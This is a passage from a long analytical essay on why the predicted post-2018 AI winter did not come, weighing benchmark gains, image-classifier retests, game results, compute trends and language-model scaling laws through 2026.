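A test is no longer useful for comparing systems once most of them pass it, so Wang and colleagues, who had created GLUE, had already begun to replace it. They asked other researchers for harder tasks, received about 30 proposals and kept eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but a system built on BERT could not do well. In one task, the program reads that a person's body cast a shadow over the grass and has to choose whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that the grass had been cut. Wang and colleagues expected that significant progress on the new test, SuperGLUE, would require substantial innovations in several areas of machine learning.

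Google's T5 model came within a point of the human score five months after the launch. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) records this result in its technical chapter, along with gains on other language tests. The table combines the report's figures with those for GLUE and the 2018 results for ARC, which consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Human estimate |
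|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 63.7 (2018) | 88.4 (July 2019) | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | Launched May 2019 | 88.9 (within five months) | 89.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable | 62 (May 2018) | 90 (June 2019) | – |
| ARC, harder questions | 27 (April 2018) | 67.7 (September 2019) | – |

The ARC scores are the most revealing in the table. The AI Index singled out ARC's questions as an area where systems were still weak because the questions require reasoning. Yet the best score had risen from 27 to 42 by November 2018, and it reached 68 in the following ten months.

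The benchmark gains reached products quickly, and this reply would have been weaker if they had not. According to AI Index (2021), Google and Microsoft had both built BERT into their search engines by March 2021. The number of commercially available pre-trained translation systems rose from 8 in 2017 to more than 24 in 2019.

Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed both tests, told the AI Index that researchers were solving hard tasks "just about as fast as we can dream them up", but that they had not solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". Results from GLUE supported the second remark. Experts had written an extra set of sentence pairs for it to check particular features of language, such as double negation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, people scored 0.80 on this set and the best systems scored 0.42. On some features the systems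 did worse than chance.

Another weak point was Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a program has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. For a long time GLUE entrants did so badly on them that many submitted the most common answer to every question. Then several groups used a rule of thumb to produce extra training examples, and the score jumped to 90.4 per cent, against about 96 for people. The jump may mean that the systems had acquired more common sense, or that the test requires less of it than its designers believed. Jack Clark of OpenAI sat on the AI Index's steering committee and was hardly a sceptic about AI. To his credit, he told readers of his newsletter, in a headline in *Import AI 120*, that the Winograd test was "not as hard as we thought".

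*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises the use of GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress in language, since each is a collection of particular tasks. SuperGLUE's single score is also partly arbitrary, because its makers had no fair way to decide which tasks matter more and so weighted them equally. These are good reasons not to say that computers could read like people in 2019, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they read better than in 2018.

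### Montezuma's Revenge and Dota 2

Results on two video games tested the sceptics' claims more directly, because Piekniewski had cited both games. He had to correct himself within days on one of them, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game is hard for a program that learns from points, because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any.

OpenAI had solved the problem of missing points by rewarding its program for reaching situations it could not predict, which led it to explore. Piekniewski found this very interesting and reasonably took it as support for his view that AI should learn to predict the state of the world. His overall opinion of the field therefore stayed the same, even though the result refuted his example of what AI could not do.

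OpenAI built a system of five neural networks to play *Dota 2*, a fast team game with five players on each side. The networks learned by playing 180 years' worth of games against themselves every day. The system beat amateur teams under rules that Piekniewski thought favoured the computer. In August 2018, with most of the restrictions gone, it lost to professionals. Piekniewski wrote that he "could not care less" about games but found the defeat hilarious. If results in games are irrelevant to progress in AI, though, so was this loss. The system beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

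The AI Index was slower than Piekniewski to correct itself. In December 2018, after OpenAI's result, its list of milestones still described *Montezuma's Revenge* as out of reach. The 2019 edition repeated this and also stated that OpenAI's system had failed to beat a professional *Dota 2* team, months after it had beaten the best one. Both mistakes made AI look weaker than it was, which is some evidence that the survey was not written to please its sponsors, who included Google and Microsoft.

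The two games show how risky it is to infer a limit from a failure. In both, a sceptic pointed to something AI could not do, and researchers achieved it with deep learning within months. The games are weaker evidence that the method would succeed elsewhere. A program can play 180 years of games in a day because losing does no harm, whereas mistakes have consequences in most work that people would pay for.

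### The slowest progress in five years

In 2018, François Chollet complained that far more researchers were producing the slowest progress in five years. This is a stronger challenge than either game, because he was comparing results with effort, and rising scores do not refute that comparison.

A series of record benchmark scores does not rule out a coming plateau. Suppose that 100 researchers raise the best score on a test by four points in a year, and a few years later 10,000 researchers raise it by three. Newspapers can report a record in both years, but the average researcher now adds less than a hundredth as much as before. If this continues, the field will reach a plateau even though the score never stops rising.

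Chollet gave no measure of progress, however, and the pace differed between areas of AI. Gains in classifying photographs on ImageNet were small by then. The best accuracy in answering open-ended questions about pictures rose by less than three points in 2019, to about 75 per cent. But progress in language was speeding up. BERT appeared the same autumn that Piekniewski quoted Chollet, and Piekniewski's long survey of the state of AI covered cars, games, robots and the inspection of solder joints without mentioning language. Someone who worked mainly on vision could have felt that the field was slowing down.

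Chollet's own conclusion, "Time for something new", was advice to researchers about what to work on. It did not imply that investors were about to leave.

### A fresh test for image classifiers

Another objection is that the scores were misleading. Machine learning researchers usually train a system on some examples and test it on others it has not seen. This works well if they use the test once. But if thousands of researchers try ideas on the same test for years and keep whatever scores best, they may end up with systems that suit those examples and do no better on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting to the test set.

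Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, checked whether it had happened. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and researchers had been competing on its 10,000 test pictures for almost ten years. The team built a second test of about 2,000 pictures that nobody had used:

1. They went back to the much larger collection from which the makers of CIFAR-10 had drawn their pictures and found the keywords behind the originals. The commonest keyword for aeroplanes turned out to be "stealth bomber".
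2. One of them picked about 9,000 candidates under the original instructions, and another threw out the unclear ones.
3. They matched the mix of keywords in the old test and removed near-copies of the old pictures.
4. Only then did they run 30 existing classifiers on the result.

Every classifier did worse on the new test. Most of the deep networks lost 4 to 10 percentage points, and two widely used designs fell from about 93 per cent to about 85. That loss equalled several years of progress on the old test.

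Piekniewski cited the study within days as an illustration of "data snooping", another name for this kind of overfitting. But Recht and colleagues had concluded that overfitting was probably not the cause. Their reasoning can be illustrated by a school that sets the same exam every year while pupils pass the questions on to the next class. Marks will rise each year. If the school then sets a new exam, marks should fall most for the latest classes, because they relied most on knowing the questions.

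The opposite happened with the classifiers, where the better systems lost less. An early deep network lost 11 points, the standard designs about 8, and the best recent one only 4, falling from 97 per cent to 93. The best system's lead over a standard one grew from 4 points on the old pictures to 8 on the new. Across all the systems, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.6 extra points on the new one. The years of competition had therefore produced real improvements, and if anything the old test understated them. The table in the 2019 follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, continues the pattern with a newer system that lost only 2.9 points.

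The team considered several explanations for the drop. They ruled out chance, since the margin of error with 2,000 pictures is only about one point. People could recognise the pictures that the systems got wrong. Near-copies in the old test accounted for at most one point, and retuning one of the systems recovered 0.6. The team thought the rest came from a slight difference between the two sets of pictures, too small for anyone to notice while choosing them.

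This supports Piekniewski's broader complaint that the systems were brittle. Nobody had tried to fool them, and the new pictures came from the same source under the same instructions, but the systems made about two to three times as many mistakes. By that measure the newer systems were no sturdier than the old ones. The best of them went from 2.9 errors in a hundred to 7, a slightly larger proportional increase than the standard designs showed. It still made the fewest mistakes on the new pictures, but an engineer who relied on the published error rate would have expected less than half the errors it made.

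Piekniewski could therefore have cited the study as evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate how well a system will work in practice, but not that the progress was an illusion.

### What a rising score leaves out

Rising scores are good evidence against the claim that progress had stopped. They are much less useful for explaining why there was no winter, because they do not identify a cause. Ben, the invented commentator who argued from the defeat of the Go champion, had the same problem. The benchmark reply is better than his in one way, since it would have been false if research had stalled along with the cars. But someone who knew only that GLUE scores had risen by 25 points could not tell whether they would keep rising or what might stop them.

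Wang and colleagues attributed the gains on GLUE to larger models, more computing power and more data, along with better designs. Anyone who had argued from those causes in 2018 would have had a reason to expect further progress, instead of only extrapolating from the scores.

Benchmarks also give a biased sample of what AI can do. The AI Index pointed out that many measures exist because a system can already partly solve the task, and asked how to measure tasks on which there is no progress. Few people hear about benchmarks on which progress is slow, because they produce few records. The AI Index's example of slow progress was the Omniglot challenge, which tests whether a program can learn a new handwritten character from a single example and then use it in several ways. Over three years, researchers had made notable progress on recognising the characters but less on the other four tasks,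 such as inventing new characters.

Finally, investors who have lost money on self-driving cars may panic and leave AI even while benchmark scores are rising. The share of AI investment that goes to such cars is more relevant to that danger than any benchmark. The summary of *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) put it at 9.9 per cent of the global total, or 7.7 billion dollars over the previous year. This was more than any other use of AI had received, but drug research and facial recognition had each received about 6 per cent.

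Piekniewski was right that autonomous vehicles came first, but if all their investors had pulled out and no others had, total investment would have fallen by about a tenth, far less than the 50 per cent that Grunewald later took as the mark of a winter. Such figures can miss what a company such as Alphabet spends on its own projects, and frightened investors might also have sold their other holdings. Still, this figure is stronger evidence against premise 5 than all the language scores together.

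### Easy questions in 2026

Piekniewski granted from the start that researchers had effectively solved the ImageNet challenge. In the version of his post that VentureBeat reprinted, he added that this did not mean they had solved vision. He thought the only problem in AI worth solving was Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do without effort, such as seeing and moving, are hard for computers, while things people find difficult are comparatively easy for them. Later evidence has supported him better on this point.

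On 24 November 2026 a team at Google published a benchmark of 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary tests measure a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can do, and hide its floor, what it can be trusted to get right every time. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

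The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, and could solve everything given four tries. But their average fell to 85.8 per cent when the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

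A high score can hide this because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right 89 per cent of the time, but twenty in a row only 54 per cent of the time. That accuracy is excellent for someone who asks one question and looks at the answer, but it is a serious weakness in a program that has to read twenty pictures in a row with nobody checking.

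Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, presumably because a model that has misread the picture then reasons from the wrong facts. The same models do outstanding work in mathematics and programming, so the contrast is close to the one Moravec described.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had got its original version wrong, so their results understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a useful check because its designers chose 2,876 visual questions for being easy for people and tested models only afterwards. They also found consistent weaknesses.

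The sceptics' point about reliability has therefore held up better than their point about progress. Scores have risen enormously on almost every test that existed in 2018, yet the best models of 2026 still make visual mistakes that few people would make. Such a mistake can be fatal in a car, but most of the money put into AI since 2018 has been for writing, programming and answering questions, which rarely require a model to count objects in a photograph.

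## The reply that deep learning improves with more computing power and data

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) appeared on 16 May, twelve days before Piekniewski forecast a winter. It reports that training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, had doubled every 3.4 months in the largest systems since 2012. (The post first gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded the next day.) Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold over six years, whereas doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase.

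OpenAI took the chart as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018. Piekniewski reproduced the chart in his own post and wrote that it "indicates the exact opposite" of what OpenAI had meant it to show. If OpenAI was right, the optimists could explain rising benchmark scores by the growth in the computing power and data that networks were getting, and could expect scores to keep rising as long as that growth continued.

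### One chart and two readings

The chart measures the computing used in training in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. OpenAI counted the operations in each network where it could, and otherwise estimated the total from the number of chips and how many days they ran. It aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

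| System | Task | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying images | 0.0058 | 1 |
| VGG | Classifying images | about 0.1 | about 20 |
| ResNet | Classifying images | 0.12 | about 20 |
| Xception | Classifying images | 5 | about 860 |
| Google's neural translation | Translation | 79 | about 14,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Playing Go | more than 1,700 | more than 300,000 |

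Piekniewski looked mainly at image classifiers. He wrote that gains had already levelled off with VGG and ResNet, at roughly ten times AlexNet's compute, and that Xception was only slightly better despite using more. Translation systems were still poor despite using as much compute as was available. The Go programs at the top of the chart could use so much, he argued, only because they generated their own data by playing. Engineers could now train AlexNet in minutes instead of days, but he saw no sign that a network a thousand times bigger would give qualitatively better results.

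The chart plots compute against date and does not show how well the systems worked, so it cannot settle the dispute. Both sides added their own claims about performance. OpenAI wrote that in many fields more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", though it admitted that massive compute sometimes only exposes the faults of existing algorithms. Piekniewski generalized from ImageNet scores, which cover one task, to deep learning as a whole.

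### Why the ImageNet scores went flat

He was right that gains on ImageNet had become small. But a score can stop rising for several reasons, and they have very different consequences:

- The method may have a limit, so that networks cannot learn to recognise pictures any better, whatever engineers give them.
- The test may have a ceiling. Some pictures carry a wrong label, or show several things when the label names only one, so even a perfect system would lose marks.
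- The data may be fixed. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training pictures, and a network that keeps growing will eventually have little more to learn from them.

Only a limit of deep learning itself supports the forecast of a plateau. If results stall because a test is no longer useful or a collection of pictures hasn't grown, researchers need a new test or more pictures.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already measured the effect of more data in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). For each of four kinds of task, they shuffled a large training set and cut it into portions, starting with as little as 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubling each time. They searched for the best-performing network size for each portion and scored all the networks on the same unseen examples. The project used about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

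In every task the error followed a power law, error ∝ *m*^β, where *m* is the number of training examples and β is a negative number that depends on the task, so within a task each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage. The last two columns below follow from the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured.

| Task | β | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
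|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times as much |

The measures of error differ between tasks, so the comparison is rough. Within each task, though, error fell very regularly as the amount of data increased. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, so a better design gave a one-off improvement, while adding data continued to reduce error.

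The group also found that small speech networks stopped improving once they lacked the capacity to learn from more data. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours. The group expected wrong labels to limit how low the error could go as well, but it had not reached that limit in any of its real applications. On ImageNet, the error was still falling at 800 pictures of each kind of object, though the study could not show what would happen with more pictures than ImageNet contains.

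Facebook tried training on more data in the same month as Piekniewski's post. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) reported training networks on billions of Instagram photographs, with their hashtags as labels, and then adapting the networks to ImageNet. Accuracy reached 85.4 per cent, against 79.8 per cent for the same networks trained on ImageNet alone. The network design and the test were the same in both cases, so the fixed set of training pictures must have held the score at 79.8.

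The details could still give sceptics some support. The networks were trained on more than a thousand times as many pictures, and their errors fell by 28 per cent. If Baidu's ImageNet curve had held that far, they would have fallen by 88 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because hashtags may name things a photograph doesn't show and Instagram pictures are not much like ImageNet's. Precision on the COCO task of finding objects within a picture rose only from 43.7 to 45.2.

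Piekniewski had written that extra compute helps little without far more data, and the Baidu and Facebook results both support that claim. But Facebook had found that much data on people's phones, which contradicts his other claim that, in practice, it was available only in simulated games.

### The researchers who gave scale as a reason

Geoffrey Hinton made the general claim most simply, in a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM. He was interviewed with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Asked what he wished people would stop asking, Hinton replied, "Is this just a bubble?" His first reason for rejecting the idea was that the technology worked, as he had told Martin Ford the year before. His second was that "it scales", meaning that it gets better with more data and a faster computer,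 without anyone having to write more code. LeCun agreed that deep learning would last but denied that scaling up existing methods would be enough.

Hinton was answering the sceptics' question directly. Several others gave scale as a reason for progress between 2016 and 2020, but some of them were answering a different question.

- Andrew Ng told MIT Technology Review in December 2016 that a winter was not coming, partly because chip makers had shown him their plans and he found them credible. He was answering the question of a winter, though more than a year before Piekniewski's post.
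- Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet who was by then at OpenAI, used the growth of compute in talks in 2018 to argue that people should take AGI in the near term seriously. This claim is much stronger than the denial of a winter, and he was not mainly replying to one.
- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. It was advice to researchers on what to work on.
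- Steve Hanson, in AIhub's 2020 conversation about winters, recalled how small the networks of the 1980s had been. He was answering the question of a winter.
- Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2020 from OpenAI's new language model GPT-3 that networks gain abilities as they grow. His target was researchers who did not believe in scale, whether or not they expected a winter.

Sutton's essay has had the most influence. He reviewed 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision and found the same pattern in each. Researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and pleased them, but then progress slowed. The breakthrough came from search and learning, general methods that could use more computation as it became cheaper. If he was right, a plateau in hand-designed systems is normal and is weak evidence about what general methods will do next.

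This argument generalises from a handful of cases, and computation won in all of them. Brooks replied within days that people had contributed more than Sutton acknowledged. For example, engineers had built into image-recognition networks the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Brooks had a good point about the history, but it is compatible with Sutton's main claim, because that built-in assumption was decades old by 2012 and had needed large collections of pictures and fast chips to prove useful.

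Hanson's comparison with the 1980s is similarly useful because backpropagation was largely the same in 1988 as in 2018, but networks and datasets had become larger and computers more powerful. That explains why earlier networks had been, in Hinton's words, "just pretty good", and why researchers who remembered that disappointment might underrate later ones.

Still, nobody on this list had quantified the gains from scale. It could be true that deep learning "scales" even if those gains shrank to almost nothing, and someone deciding whether to pay for a network ten times bigger would want to know how much better it would be.

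### The scaling law of January 2020

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported how much language models improve with more computing power and data. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained many networks to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and measured the networks' error.

The measure is called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability *p* to "chocolate". The loss on that word is −ln *p*, and the loss on a text is the average over all its tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that gave each a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

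Kaplan and colleagues varied the networks from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the training text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found that when the size of the network and the amount of text suit the budget, loss falls with compute *C* as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

The formula held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since making it up to 40 times wider relative to its depth changed the loss by only a few per cent. At least for Transformers, the kind of network Kaplan and colleagues used, this goes against Piekniewski's view that researchers could not simply scale networks up and had to fiddle with particular designs.

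Piekniewski had asked whether networks a thousand times bigger than AlexNet were a thousand times as capable. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the formula gives

1,000^(−0.05) = 10^(−0.15) ≈ 0.71,

so the loss falls by about 29 per cent. A single doubling lowers it by 3.4 per cent, and halving it takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. On the face of it this vindicates him. Kaplan and colleagues themselves pointed out that a power law means diminishing returns.

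But a 29 per cent fall in loss does not mean a 29 per cent gain in ability, or a gain of any other percentage. Turning the loss back into probabilities shows the difference. With the paper's constants, increasing computation from 0.001 to 1 petaflop/s-day lowers the loss from 3.75 to 2.66. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token then rises roughly threefold, from about 1 in 43 to 1 in 14.

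The size of the improvement also depends on where zero is set. Some loss will remain however good the model is, because writers are free to choose their words and nobody can predict them perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from this floor would be a more meaningful measure, and offered 1.7 as a very rough estimate of the floor. If that is correct, the distance in the example falls from 2.05 to 0.96, a drop of 53 per cent. By the other two measures, the same improvement is a drop of 29 per cent and a threefold gain. There is no fact about which of these is the increase in capability, or therefore about whether a model is "1000x as capable".

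An average can also hide the changes that users care about. Suppose that one token in a thousand of some text is the answer to a multiplication, and that a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. Its average loss falls by only 0.0045, too little to notice on a chart, but it has gone from getting almost every multiplication wrong to getting most of them right. Kaplan and colleagues made the general point by comparing it to the economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies produced it.

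A large fall in loss may bring no ability that anybody wants, and the paper left open whether lower loss would lead to better results on useful language tasks. Four months later, GPT-3 provided strong evidence that it would. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest network in the paper. It could translate, do simple sums and answer questions when given a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it separately for any of these tasks. Branwen based his argument on this evidence.

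### How the law changed

The paper contained its own forecast of a plateau. By its formulas, the best use of ten times the compute was a network about five times bigger trained on about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the network should grow more than the text even though loss falls faster with data than with parameters. Compute is roughly six times the product of the two, so extra text uses up the compute budget just as extra parameters do. But text that grows this slowly must eventually contain too little information to support the predicted fall in loss. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance there.

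Companies have since used far more data, and the models have kept improving. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) mention hundreds of trillions of tokens of training text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made the main revision in 2022. They found that earlier researchers had underestimated the benefit of longer training because they had not adjusted the settings to the length of each run. By the DeepMind team's measurements, parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about three times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had used about the same compute to train four times as many parameters on less than a quarter of the text.

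Developers now depart from this rule too. They train smaller networks on far more text than the formula recommends, up to a hundred times more according to Patel and Han, because smaller networks are cheaper to run once customers are using them.

Recent versions of the law also include the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and treats it as a local fit to measurements, with a slope that can differ from one range to the next. Nobody has derived the law from a theory that would guarantee it holds over the next thousandfold increase in compute. A forecaster who relied on it in 2020 was extrapolating, like someone extending a line of benchmark scores, but from a trend that covered eight orders of magnitude and related loss to compute, a cause of the improvement.

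The revision strengthened one of Piekniewski's objections. Kaplan and colleagues had written that "big models may be more important than big data." But if data matter as much as model size, the field will stall if it cannot get more data, even if it buys more chips.

### Where the data came from

People had to label ImageNet's pictures one at a time, and a field that depends on such labels does run short of them. A network can learn from text without hand labeling because, as Hinton told Ford in 2018, when it learns to predict the next word, the next word is itself the label. This is self-supervised learning, and Piekniewski himself proposed a similar remedy for vision.

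Kaplan and colleagues collected their training text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping those whose links had earned at least three points from other users. This gave them 20 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. Each token serves as a label, because the model is trained to predict it and the text supplies the correct answer. The collection therefore held some 19,000 times as many labels as ImageNet, and nobody had written any of them for that purpose.

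The cost of data made language more promising than vision, although the Baidu figures seemed to imply the opposite in 2018. Predicting words had the shallowest curve of the four tasks, and Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need significantly more data for a significant improvement. Language models needed a vast increase in text, but text was free on the web, whereas vision needed nine times as many labelled pictures to halve its error, and somebody had to pay for those.

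Video from a car's camera also provides labels without human annotation, because a model can be trained to predict the next frame just as a language model is trained to predict the next word. This helped self-driving cars less than it helped language models.

Customers often want the kinds of text that people have already put on the web, such as letters, recipes and computer code, so a network that predicts such text well is close to being a product. A network that predicts the next frame of a video has learned something about how the world moves, but it still has to learn what to do. A recording of a driver braking, for example, doesn't show what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked.

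People also tend to write about unusual events. A newspaper will report a horse on the motorway but not the journeys that went normally. A camera records events about as often as they occur, so nearly all of its footage shows ordinary driving, and the edge cases that delayed self-driving cars remain rare in it.

The products differed most in how much improvement they needed. Under a power law, gains are large at first, but each further step takes more data. If the errors of a car's vision fell with data at the rate in the table for ImageNet, the fastest of the four tasks, halving them would take nine times the data. Reducing them a thousandfold, the kind of improvement that Moore's figures for self-driving cars suggested, would take about five billion times the data. A translation program, by contrast, is noticeably more useful once its errors halve.

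The same law can therefore explain both rapid progress in language and slow progress in driving. Neither Hinton nor Sutton put it this way in 2019, but someone who had combined the Baidu curves with Moore's arithmetic could have done so in August 2018.

### Jerome Pesenti and the cost of scale

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told Wired in December 2019 that the field would soon "hit the wall". He accepted that deep learning improves with scale but worried about the cost. He said the cost of the leading experiments was rising tenfold every year and had reached seven figures, and that nobody could afford for it to reach nine or ten.

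The arithmetic supports his argument. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. Starting from $5 million and growing tenfold each year, the hardware bill would reach $5 billion in 2021 and $5 trillion in 2024, more than the $1 trillion the whole world spent on hardware in a year. Cheaper chips would delay this by a year or so at most. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked what would happen if it continued.

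OpenAI had partly answered Pesenti in advance. It conceded in its post that cost would eventually limit the trend, but argued that the trend could continue for several more years. Companies used most of their AI chips to run finished models for customers, so they could switch some of those chips to training or afford to buy many more if the results were worth the money.

Pesenti was right about the pace of growth, and OpenAI was wrong. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the old trend would have produced about ten doublings. By this estimate, the trend ended around the time OpenAI published it.

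Yet progress did not hit a wall in those years, when BERT and GPT-3 appeared, probably because language research had used far less compute than games research. AlphaGo Zero took more than 1,700 petaflop/s-days to master the board game Go in 2017, and GPT-3 took roughly twice as much in 2020. The record for compute had hardly risen, but researchers were now using that much on a task with millions of potential customers and free data.

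Pesenti was wrong about how much anyone would pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars to train, a nine-figure sum, and companies have since spent far more. They could spend this much because investors and customers had seen what earlier models could do.

Scale is an incomplete reply to forecasts of a winter, because more compute makes better models only if someone pays for it. If investors had abandoned everything called AI in 2019 because self-driving cars had failed, the scaling law would still have been true, but nobody would have had the money to use it.

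OpenAI later traced the compute used by learning systems back to 1959 and found that the earlier winters had made little difference to it. This seems to close this gap, but the figures leave out expert systems, where much of the money had gone. The learning experiments of the 1970s and 1980s were also so small that a professor could continue them through a funding crisis on a computer the university already owned. A model that needs a building full of chips depends much more on its backers.

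### OpenAI's loss figures of 2026

For years outsiders could not check whether the leading models were still improving at prediction, because companies kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its own. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore thinks progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. Hinton said something similar in 2019. By the time Pachocki wrote, OpenAI had spent billions on this approach.

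The figures measure pretraining loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own computer code that the models had not seen. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

These look modest as probabilities. GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a probability of 37 per cent, GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent, and the model that made discoveries in mathematics gave it 47 per cent. Those percentages alone would not have shown that the last ten points or so separated a clever chatbot from a system that could settle open problems. The 2020 paper was right to warn that smooth improvement in loss may hide qualitative changes.

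In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. So pretraining had not reached a plateau. Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on the scaling law and had since co-founded Anthropic, shows in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's curve also falls over time.

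It is less clear that the figures support the scaling law in particular. Under a power law, steady growth in compute lowers the loss by a constant percentage each year, so the yearly fall should shrink slightly. A sevenfold acceleration must have some further cause. Several are possible:

- OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had by common report failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once.
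- The measurement may be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. The set of code is small, and OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz himself doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.
- Data and methods may have improved. Patel and Han trained small networks with each year's published methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made a given amount of compute go 12 times as far, and better methods made it go 3.7 times as far.

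Raschka considers the figures good evidence that pretraining has not stalled, but he would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Unlike OpenAI's 2018 figures, which covered compute but not performance, these leave out compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

Patel and Han's experiment also qualifies Hinton's remark that the technology gets better without anyone writing more code, because people wrote a great deal of code to find, extract and filter the better data. The result may not hold for the largest models, since small networks can store little and gain more from carefully chosen text. If it does hold, progress could slow when good text runs out, unless text written by AI systems can replace it. Patel and Han did not test that and have no particular reason to expect a slowdown.

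Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. This middle period is the most awkward part of the record for anyone who attributes all progress to scale. A sceptic with access to OpenAI's internal figures in 2025 could have cited the nearly flat line as proof of a plateau.

The models still improved greatly in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two of them, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) found something similar among models that anyone can download. With pretraining loss held constant, their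 scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. A large share of recent progress has therefore come from a stage of training that the scaling law of 2020 did not cover.

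## The replies that admitted the limits and expected new methods

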